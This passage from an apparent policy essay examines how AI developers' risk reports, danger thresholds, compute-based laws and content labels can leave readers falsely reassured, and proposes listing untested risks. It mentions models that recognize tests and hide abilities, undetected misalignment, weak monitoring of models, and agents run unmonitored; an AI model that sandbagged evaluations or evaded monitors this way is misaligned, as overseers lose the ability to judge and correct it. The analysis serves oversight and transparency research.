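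If METR had only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is fairly strong evidence that outside customers had not done this, since they would have good reason to publicize it, but weaker evidence about research inside a company that prefers to keep its methods secret.

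### What "not reached" leaves out

When a model is just below a danger threshold, its successors may soon cross it. If the relevant ability doubles every four months and a new model has 60 percent of the threshold level, its successors will reach the threshold in about three months. Nearly five months passed between Anthropic's first risk report and the July date that its second one describes. A finding that a threshold has not been reached could therefore be out of date before the next report, so the updates in Anthropic's system cards are important.

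Some verdicts rest on evidence that is already old when they appear. Anthropic (2025) finalized a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 on October 26, 2025, but had stopped collecting evidence for it on August 20. The company had determined that the model did not cross its threshold for AI research at the time, so its policy did not yet depend on the report's argument.

Thresholds can also change. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two reports that both conclude "not reached" may therefore define the threshold differently, and a reader would need to check the definitions before comparing the results.

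Readers also can't tell from the verdict how strong the tests were. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide what it can do. In March, METR (2026) raised the concern that such awareness weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders can hardly tell whether training made it safer or just taught it to do well on such benchmarks.

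Finally, a danger that a report doesn't rate may still be serious. Anthropic's August risk report has no separate threat model for cyberattacks, a category in which OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical". Anthropic publishes cyber test results in its system cards, but someone who read only the risk report would not find a rating for cyberattacks.

### The disappearance of persuasion

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered the risk that a model might be unusually good at changing people's beliefs. In the system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion and lower in every other category. The model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI also rated o1 and GPT-4.5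 "medium" for persuasion.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks only dangers that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

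One reasonable argument for this is that propaganda's harm depends on who spreads it and how many people see it, which a test of the model alone can't measure. But investigators tend to find a campaign after it has started, and a company can watch only its own services. A model's ability to persuade is measurable, as the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues on AI-written policy arguments showed. Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025 and added a critical level for harmful manipulation.

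Whatever the merits of dropping the public persuasion rating, OpenAI's later assessments of biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement don't show whether a model would still count as "medium" for persuasion. Regular readers could notice that the category was gone, but someone whose first OpenAI card was the one for GPT-6.2 would have no reason to look for it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report

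*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, discusses the implications of Anthropic's August report for security. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still support "very low". The report covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. Model cards usually accompany releases, so a risk report may be the only public assessment of an unreleased model.

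Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the rating depends heavily on that misalignment being absent.

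Anthropic names four limitations of this argument. Models might have more hidden ability than the company believes, and they might recognize tests more often. Their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as they grow. Some misalignment might appear only in particular situations and be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The report includes a review by Claude, which can catch errors but doesn't replace an independent review.

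Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

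That last doubt affects how much a reader can learn from the rating. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and that the methods produce a "low" rating 95 percent of the time when the risk really is low. If the methods would also produce a "low" rating 10 percent of the time when the risk is high, the rating should reduce the reader's estimate to under 3 percent. If they would do so 60 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 14 percent.

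METR's reason for agreeing also matters, because reassurance based on a model's limited ability no longer holds once models become capable enough. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 20 percent chance of being badly misaligned, that such a model has a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and that safeguards have a 50 percent chance of failing. The overall risk is 0.1 percent. If a later model has a 20 percent chance of being capable enough, the overall risk rises to 2 percent, even though the chances of misalignment and safeguard failure haven't changed.

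The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Because of these examples, they thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a plausible reason to withhold the examples, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade the monitors. The public version has a section on the limitations of monitoring, but its general admission of weaknesses evidently left a better impression than the specific examples did.

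Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they could not check Anthropic's claims against its data. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

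METR had much more access for a second assessment, on automated research, which it published on November 5. Anthropic had concluded that the July models had not crossed its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

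The two judgments are compatible, because an early warning threshold is supposed to lie well before the point of catastrophe. A model can cross it while the risk is still low, and a model below it can be risky for some unrelated reason. Readers who equate "below the threshold" with "safe" will therefore overestimate the risk of some models and underestimate the risk of others. Crossing the threshold matters in practice for Anthropic because it would call for additional safeguards.

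Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so even someone who trusts METR's honesty might have reached a different interpretation.

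Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. She also writes that no company's public safety claims adequately cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations, so she has a stake in how people regard outside evaluators, but more openness would also expose METR's work to criticism.

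Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This better access would address the main weakness of the October review, but it would not by itself let the public see more, as the redactions in November show.

### Who has to report

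Developers began publishing threshold reports voluntarily, and laws now require some developers to publish or submit something similar. The main rules apply to models trained using more than a certain total number of arithmetic operations.

| Rule | Compute line | Who receives the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The public, in summary; a state office for risks from internal use |
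| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations | The EU's AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary |

Under SB 53, a developer above the law's compute threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must explain in the framework how it defines its risk thresholds, but it chooses where to set them. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control. Mass persuasion would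 rarely fit that definition.

Companies may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a false claim about a test could break that rule, but the rule is probably less effective against a document that omits a danger and contains only true statements.

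The European code is broader. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, must assess every covered model for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for European regulators even though it no longer tracks persuasion in its own framework. But the code requires a public summary only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so regulators may receive results that the public never sees.

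A company can also have two sets of commitments, only one of which is legally enforceable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list of criticisms in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, weaker, and places no binding requirements on internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. He also points out that the company supported SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version. If Calvin's description is right, readers are mistaken if they assume that California can enforce everything in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

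### What a line at 10²⁶ operations covers

Under California's SB 53, training a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations makes a company a "frontier developer", but the company must publish release reports only for models that are themselves above that threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. By that count, SB 53 required release reports for fewer than half of the year's Claude models. Anthropic's cards for the others go beyond what the law requires, and a developer less interested in publishing could omit them.

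A rough calculation shows how a powerful model can fall below the line. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model that uses 300 billion parameters at a time and trains on 50 trillion tokens needs

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is 10 percent below the threshold in California's SB 53 and nine times above the European one. If the developer then spent another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶, because SB 53 counts later training. The number of covered models therefore depends partly on whether companies and regulators count the same things.

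Better methods will lower coverage further. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a sixth each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It would then fall below the European threshold too, but be just as dangerous. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 partly addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, meaning cheaper models trained on the frontier model's output.

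Outsiders can't reliably tell which models a rule covers. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, so anyone who relied on them would have overestimated how many models the law covers. A missing report may mean that a company broke the law or that the law didn't apply to the model.

A limit could instead use a measure of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the discussion but sees drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

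### Government testing on unpublished terms

The US government also tests models before release, but it has not published the terms. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject on June 2, 2026. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order requires national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and design a framework under which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government can get access up to 30 days before release.

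Officially, this is not a licensing system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the order's clause that nothing in it authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Stratfor reports that on June 26 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to organizations the government had vetted, and that Anthropic said the department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small approved group. Lawfare and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, both conclude that the system amounts to licensing in practice.

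The administration finished the framework by early August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records, and on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 documents (60 pages) it had found. One is a seven-page text titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

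Test results have also become harder to find. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) said that a federal testing body had been told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The testing body's independence is also in question. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) says that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center, now called CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

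A model can be released without government clearance, either because its developer never submitted it for testing or because its cyber score was too low for the framework to apply. The classified benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model could fall outside the framework and still be dangerous in biology. But people who know that the government tests powerful models, and has forced some off the market, may easily assume that a model on sale has passed.

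The formula for warning-only labels shows roughly how large the error could be. Suppose one new model in ten is seriously dangerous, and officials block 80 percent of the dangerous models they examine and none of the safe ones. If they examine every model, the chance that a released model is dangerous falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If they examine only 30 percent, it falls to about 8 percent. Without the terms or any figures on how many models agencies have examined, the public can't tell which result is closer to the truth.

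Withdrawing a model does not necessarily show that it crossed a danger threshold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June decision came after Amazon reported a way around a model's safeguards, and did not rest on formal testing or agreed thresholds. If so, the models' return in July was not evidence that they had passed a test.

### Whether anyone was misled

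All of these gaps are documented, but there is much less evidence that they misled readers. As with model cards, no published experiment appears to have tested this, though a few cases come closer to showing it.

In one case, METR's expert reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing the withheld examples, so readers who had only the public version probably thought too well of it. This evidence comes from a single team with no comparison group, and it concerns only one part of the argument. METR still agreed with the overall rating.

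The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off in these chats for eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded its February safety verdict when it disclosed the problem in August. Anyone who had accepted the February verdict was too confident, but they had relied on what the company told them rather than drawn a false conclusion from missing information. The verdict was wrong because the company had not noticed the lapse.

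Experienced readers sometimes state what they assume about omissions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in Mowshowitz's newsletter, views the August report favorably on the presumption that Anthropic has not silently left out the worst. The company disclosed several embarrassing episodes, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Such disclosures make the presumption more reasonable, although outsiders can't confirm it.

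The Next Web reported that Axios and most other outlets led with the misalignment rating, which had got worse, rather than the reassuring part of the verdict. Someone following the news in August would have learned that Anthropic was more worried about misalignment than before, but could easily have missed the eleven months without filters.

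## Ways of telling readers what was not checked

Platforms and developers can try to prevent false reassurance by saying what they haven't checked. Researchers have tested some ways of doing this on readers, but others are only proposals.

| Remedy | Test on readers |
|---|---|
| Labels on items that pass as well as those that fail | Yes, with headlines |
| A visible "not checked" mark | None |
| A statement of the share of items checked | None that compared readers with and without it |
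| A mark on authentic photographs and recordings | Yes for media with a record of origin, none for media without one |
| More detail in AI labels | Yes, with images |
| An AI label combined with a warning | Yes for warnings that a post may mislead, none for "not verified" |
| A fixed list of risks with rows for untested ones | Only with product descriptions |
| A statement of scope beside the finding | Only with audit reports |
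| Version, date and number of runs | None |
| Reasons for redactions | None |
| Outside review of the full text | Only with audit reports, by comparing levels of review |

### Marks on posts

Two-sided labeling, which marks true posts as well as false ones, has the most direct evidence. In the 2019 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, though they also made people less willing to share accurate headlines that had no stamp. Labeling true posts adds less work than it may seem, because checkers have to examine a post before they know which label it deserves. However, mistakes do more harm, because a false post that checkers wrongly pass gets a "TRUE" stamp, whereas under warning-only labeling it would stay unlabeled. And if checkers start with the most suspicious posts, the lack of a label should still affect what readers believe about a post.

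A platform could instead put "not checked" on every post that nobody has examined, much as Maricopa County wrote "not participating" where a restaurant's grade would have been. This would correct people who think a blank means "verified". But if checkers reach 5 percent of posts, the mark will appear on the other 95 percent, and people may soon stop noticing it. If they do notice it, it may work like a general warning, which lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones in the study by Clayton and colleagues. Showing the mark only when someone is about to share a post would reduce the clutter, but that is also untested.

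Stating how much the platform checks addresses the main error in the Bayesian model, which is assuming too much coverage. Readers need to know what share of false posts the checkers catch, which can differ greatly from the share of all posts they check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are false, and checkers examine 200 posts, including 50 of the false ones. They have checked 2 percent of all posts but caught half of the false ones. A platform can't know exactly what share it catches, because it doesn't know how many false posts it missed. It could estimate the share by examining a random sample of posts, as outside auditors have done for deepfakes.

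Pennycook and colleagues told everyone in the 2019 experiment that fact-checkers had covered 75 percent of the headlines, so their results can't show what difference the statement made. Such a statement may not be enough. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels raised belief in miscaptioned photographs even though most people in the perfectly labeled group suspected that some AI images had no label.

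To mark authentic media at the source, a camera or news organization attaches a signed record to a genuine photograph. An honest photographer has a reason to keep this record, unlike an AI label, which someone posting a deepfake has every reason to remove. But as more genuine photographs are marked, an unmarked one becomes less likely to be genuine. Suppose half the photographs in a feed are genuine and none of the fakes are marked. If 10 percent of the genuine photographs are marked, an unmarked one has a 47 percent chance of being genuine. If 80 percent are marked, the chance falls to 17 percent, and a witness whose old phone can't add the mark may find that nobody believes a real picture.

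Authentic media can also mislead. Höltervennhoff and colleagues paired a genuine photograph of a 2014 fire with a false claim about Sean Combs's mansion. That photograph could have carried such a mark. A date in the record could expose the false claim, but only to someone who opened the record.

### AI labels with more information

Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that a plain AI label can push people's judgments of truth in the wrong direction. Between March and May 2024, they showed 433 participants eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight. Four were accurate and four repeated rumors that experts had debunked. The survey software chose at random which posts had a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's reliability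 from 1 to 5.

Accurate posts scored 0.21 points lower with the label than without it, while false posts scored higher with it. Among people with more negative attitudes toward AI, the label lowered the scores of accurate posts more. It still raised the scores of false posts about food among these people, but by less.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, and also as cold, which hurts careful explanations. They add that people in China view AI more favorably than people in the West do, which may be why Western studies have not found the same pattern.

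A simpler explanation is that the label made people less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had selected accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If doubt moves ratings toward the middle of the scale, accurate posts will be rated lower and false ones higher, even if nobody trusts AI more.

The experiment also had no group that saw only unlabeled posts, so some of the gap between labeled and unlabeled accurate posts may be an implied authenticity effect. The study used only four accurate and four false posts, and it needs repeating before anyone redesigns labels because of it.

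Lin and Zhang propose a dual label, which would add a second notice to the AI label, such as "This information has not been independently verified; please interpret with caution." Only AI posts would carry this "not checked" mark. If the AI label works by making people unsure, a second caution could further reduce belief in accurate posts. They also suggest tiered labels, with a simple notice for brand advertising and more detailed ones for subjects such as health. They did not test either proposal.

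Wittenberg and colleagues ran the closest test of a combined label, comparing labels about how a post was made with labels about its potential to mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts. Labels that warned of harm, with or without the AI notice, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Somebody has to judge that a post is misleading before such a warning is added, so a platform can't add it automatically to everything made with AI.

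Adding detail to a label seems to improve people's opinion of the label more than their judgment of the picture. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed six AI-made images to 105 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates. The basic label was "AI-generated". A longer one also described the image and named the model that made it, and the longest added that the image might not accurately represent real events.

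Participants rated the longest label 0.70 points clearer than the basic one on a five-point scale, and 1.15 points more informative. Label length had no significant effect on how believable they found the images or whether they would like, share or comment on them. They also saw two ordinary photographs without labels as filler. Chen and colleagues did not analyze the photographs separately, so the study can't show whether fuller labels change what people infer when an image has no label.

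LeeYouk built a more elaborate system in which creators can attach their source images, explain why they used AI and mark the altered parts of a picture. Fifteen viewers who tried it consulted this information, but they did not always trust the content when they approved of the creator's disclosure. They were right to separate the two, since an honest account of how someone made a picture doesn't show that the event happened. LeeYouk also cites an experiment in which detailed notices about AI in news articles led readers to check more sources, but also made them trust the articles less and less willing to subscribe.

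### A row for every risk

In a model card, the equivalent of a "not checked" mark is a fixed list of risks with a row for each one, even those that were not tested. Readers then don't have to remember which risks are missing. The list also makes model cards comparable, because a developer can't quietly drop a category that it used to report.

Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, propose the same thing for medicines, using empty cells in standard tables to show gaps in the evidence. Regulators increasingly approve drugs based on laboratory measurements or scans, before anyone knows whether patients live longer or feel better. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians*, which examines official drug information in Europe, argues that failing to mention such gaps can reinforce patients'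 misplaced confidence in new treatments.

The best evidence that readers use empty rows comes from the car experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, in which students gave much less weight to the described attributes when a list also named the missing ones. The students were only asked how important each attribute on that list was, so they may have thought harder than they would about an empty row in a long table. Readers can also mistake an empty row for a formatting error or a risk that doesn't apply, so writing "not tested" in it would be safer.

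If each developer writes its own list of dangers, it can leave out the ones it would rather not discuss. If a regulator writes one list for everyone, the regulator may be slow to add new dangers, and readers may think that eight rows cover everything that could go wrong. Developers might also run a trivial test just to fill a row, so each row needs enough detail for readers to judge how good the test was.

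A trial with model cards could follow the design of *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*. That study randomly gave adults in the United States and Norway one of six summaries of research on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19 infection, then tested how well they understood the benefits, the harms and whether there was enough evidence. One group in the new trial could see a list of tested risks, and another could see the same list with the untested risks added.

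### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what developers should report about each test in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Their standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) for chemical and biological dangers. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. They worked on it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

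Several of the criteria would help with the problems described earlier. A developer should say which version of the model it tested, whether it released that same version, and which safeguards were switched on. It should give the number of runs and a margin of error. It should also state in advance, if it can, which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, so that readers can tell whether a score of 55 percent is reassuring.

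Developers also get credit under the standard for saying that they didn't run a test. For example, a developer should report results under other conditions, such as with different tools or safeguards, or say that it didn't test under those conditions. If software graded the answers, the developer should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. These statements work like a "not tested" row within a single test.

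*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question or said what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. Even for its best-documented test, the Gemini report met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude and 11 of 20 for o3. The reports came out before the STREAM standard, so the scores don't show whether developers would follow it.

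Two of the gaps could easily have changed a reader's impression. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests and about as well on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

On a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent when they had to choose one correct answer per question, which suggested no progress. When the test's makers later asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but only a reader who knew the test well would have seen why the format mattered.

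McCaslin and colleagues say that many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet, so meeting them should be little work for developers. They stress that STREAM grades the reporting, not the model's safety. A developer could get full marks for a thorough account of a dangerous model or a badly chosen test. A report that omits manipulation or cyberattacks could also get full marks, because the standard applies to each test in the report and not to the choice of dangers. Developers would therefore also need a fixed list of risks.

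### What readers make of a limited audit

Auditors have long had to explain when they checked something less than fully. A company that hires them to check its sustainability report can choose "reasonable" assurance, the level required for public companies' financial statements, or "limited" assurance, which involves much less work. For limited assurance, the auditors write only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a serious error, and they usually add that such a review is "substantially less in scope than an examination". The auditors may also have checked only part of the report, so CFA Institute (2024) advises against assuming that assurance covers everything in it.

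In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers understand the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. They gave 117 MBA students and 110 experienced auditors a fictional company's account of its water use, along with an auditor's report that provided one of the two levels. The students noticed the limits and were less confident in the account when assurance was limited, but they were more confident than the auditors who read the same report. With reasonable assurance, the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly.

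Ordinary readers would probably do worse because they can miss the wording, whereas participants in the experiment had to answer questions about the level of assurance correctly before they could continue. The auditors' confidence is an imperfect measure of how much confidence was justified, but auditors know how little work a limited review involves.

Readers can understand a limited check better when it is compared with a fuller one. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, varied whether audit reports explained how limited assurance differs from reasonable assurance, the fuller check. Without the explanation, readers couldn't tell the two apart. When only limited assurance reports included it, as the rules then required, only readers who already knew more about auditing could tell them apart. When both kinds of report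 included it, less informed readers could too.

Disclaimers in other experiments had mixed results. Chen and colleagues' longest label warned that an image might not represent real events, but the warning did not noticeably change how believable people found the images. In Enke's experiment, a one-line reminder about hidden numbers largely corrected many participants' estimates. The reminder appeared during the task, and participants already knew how to allow for the missing numbers. A disclaimer therefore seems more likely to work if readers see it while making the judgment and know how to adjust for the missing information.

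A statement of what was not checked is more useful when it appears beside the verdict and compares the test with a fuller one. For example, it could say, "We used exam questions, which can show that the model lacks this knowledge, but we did not run a trial with people, which would show how much the model helps them." A sentence such as "our tests have limitations" on page 180 of a system card is too far from the verdict and makes no such comparison.

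### Redactions and outside reviewers

A developer that removes text from a report can still tell readers what kind of material it removed, how much and why. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a test question about modifying a pathogen. The pathogen's name is blacked out, and the steps removed from the answer are replaced by a note of their length, about 600 words. Readers can see how difficult the question is without learning how to do anything dangerous.

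They also recommend that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The statement must address the withheld material. "We reviewed the report" would help a reader much less than "the withheld examples lowered our opinion of the monitoring." METR reached roughly that conclusion about Anthropic's August 2026 report after reading the internal version.

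Bhaskar and colleagues' results suggest that more checking may work better than improving the disclaimer, since readers and auditors agreed about reasonable assurance without any new wording. They did not study whether the extra checking was worth the cost. An AI evaluator has fewer settled rules to follow than an auditor, so its approval may be harder to interpret. TRUSTe's privacy seal shows that outside approval can be worthless if the reviewer asks too little of the companies that pay it.

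### Distrust and misuse

Developers may worry that a long list of gaps will make people distrust everything in a report, and there is some evidence for this. Detailed AI notices reduced trust in news articles, and students liked a car less when a list named its missing attributes. But if a developer hasn't tested for most of the listed dangers, readers should have less confidence in the model. The list does harm only if readers also stop believing the tests that the developer did run.

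Wang and colleagues write that stating uncertainty may slightly reduce trust in the numbers but perhaps not in the source. A specific list of what was not checked should reduce trust less than a general warning, because readers can see which conclusions to doubt.

Developers who list what they did not test could lose customers to those who don't. If two companies pass the same three tests, but only one also lists five dangers it did not test for, that company may look worse. This is a good reason to require the same list from every developer instead of making it voluntary.

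The list could also show someone who wants to misuse the model where the developer hasn't looked, especially if it is specific. "We did not test for help with chemical weapons" is of little use to an attacker, because anyone can try asking the model, but "We did not test whether this method gets around the filter" gives them a method to try. A developer can name the danger in public and share details of untested methods only with a reviewer, at least until it has fixed the problem. If an untested danger is too serious even to name, the developer probably shouldn't release the model before testing for it.

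### Rewriting "The model passed our safety evaluations"

Suppose a developer has tested a model for three of the eight risks on a common list. "The model passed our safety evaluations" may be true, but it would leave most readers with the wrong impression. A better version might begin like this:

> We tested version 2.1 for three of the eight risks on the common list, and it stayed within our limits on all three. We did not test the other five, so we don't know whether it stays within our limits on those.

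The table below would appear directly under these sentences. All the details are invented.

| Risk | Result | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Within limit | Average score of 38% in five runs of 150 questions; limit 60% |
| Cyberattacks | Within limit | Completed 4 of 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each; limit 10 tasks |
| Deleting data without permission | Within limit | No deletions in 300 separate tasks, so the true rate is probably below 1%; limit 1% |
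| Help with chemical weapons | Not tested | No qualified testers available before release |
| Manipulation | Not tested | No test that we consider reliable |
| Escaping human control | Not tested | Test planned for January 2027 |
| Advice on self-harm | Not tested | Version 2.0 stayed within its limit |
| Leaking personal data | Not tested | Version 2.0 stayed within its limit |

A short note would follow:

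> We ran these tests from November 2 to 13, 2026, on the version we released, with its safeguards switched off. We set the limits before testing. For biology, we used exam questions and did not run a trial with people. We have withheld the questions because they could help someone make a weapon. The national testing institute has read all the questions, and we have attached its opinion.

The first change is to put the number of risks tested before the good news. A journalist who quotes only the opening sentence will then still report that the developer tested three of eight risks. The five untested risks leave a lot of uncertainty, even for a reader who is 90 percent sure that the model is safe from each one. If that reader treats the risks as independent, they should put the chance that it is safe from all five at only 59 percent.

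"Stayed within our limits" replaces "passed" because a pass means little to someone who doesn't know the standard. The table gives each limit so readers can decide whether it is strict enough. The note also says the developer set the limits in advance, since a company that chooses them afterward can make any model pass.

"Version 2.1" replaces "the model", and the note gives the dates and the state of the safeguards. If the developer updates the model in December, readers will know these results are for the older version. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do after getting around them, but not how well they work.

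Readers can judge how strong each result is from the numbers of questions, tasks and runs. For the deletion test, the developer also explains what readers can conclude from a clean record, so that they don't take "no deletions" to mean that the model never deletes anything.

Each untested risk has its own row with the reason it was not tested, because different reasons have different implications. A test planned for January will presumably fill the gap. If no reliable test for manipulation exists, other developers' manipulation results deserve suspicion too. A developer who writes "Version 2.0 stayed within its limit" is arguing that the update was small, which a reader can question.

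Low and Boo found that readers understand a limited check better when they know what a fuller one involves, so the note compares exam questions with a trial with people. Its last two sentences explain the redaction and give readers an outside opinion on what they can't see.

Nobody has tested this version on readers, and some would no doubt skip the table. But writing "not tested" also has a legal advantage over saying nothing. If the developer had run a chemical weapons test and hidden a bad result, the words "not tested" would be false, and California's SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.
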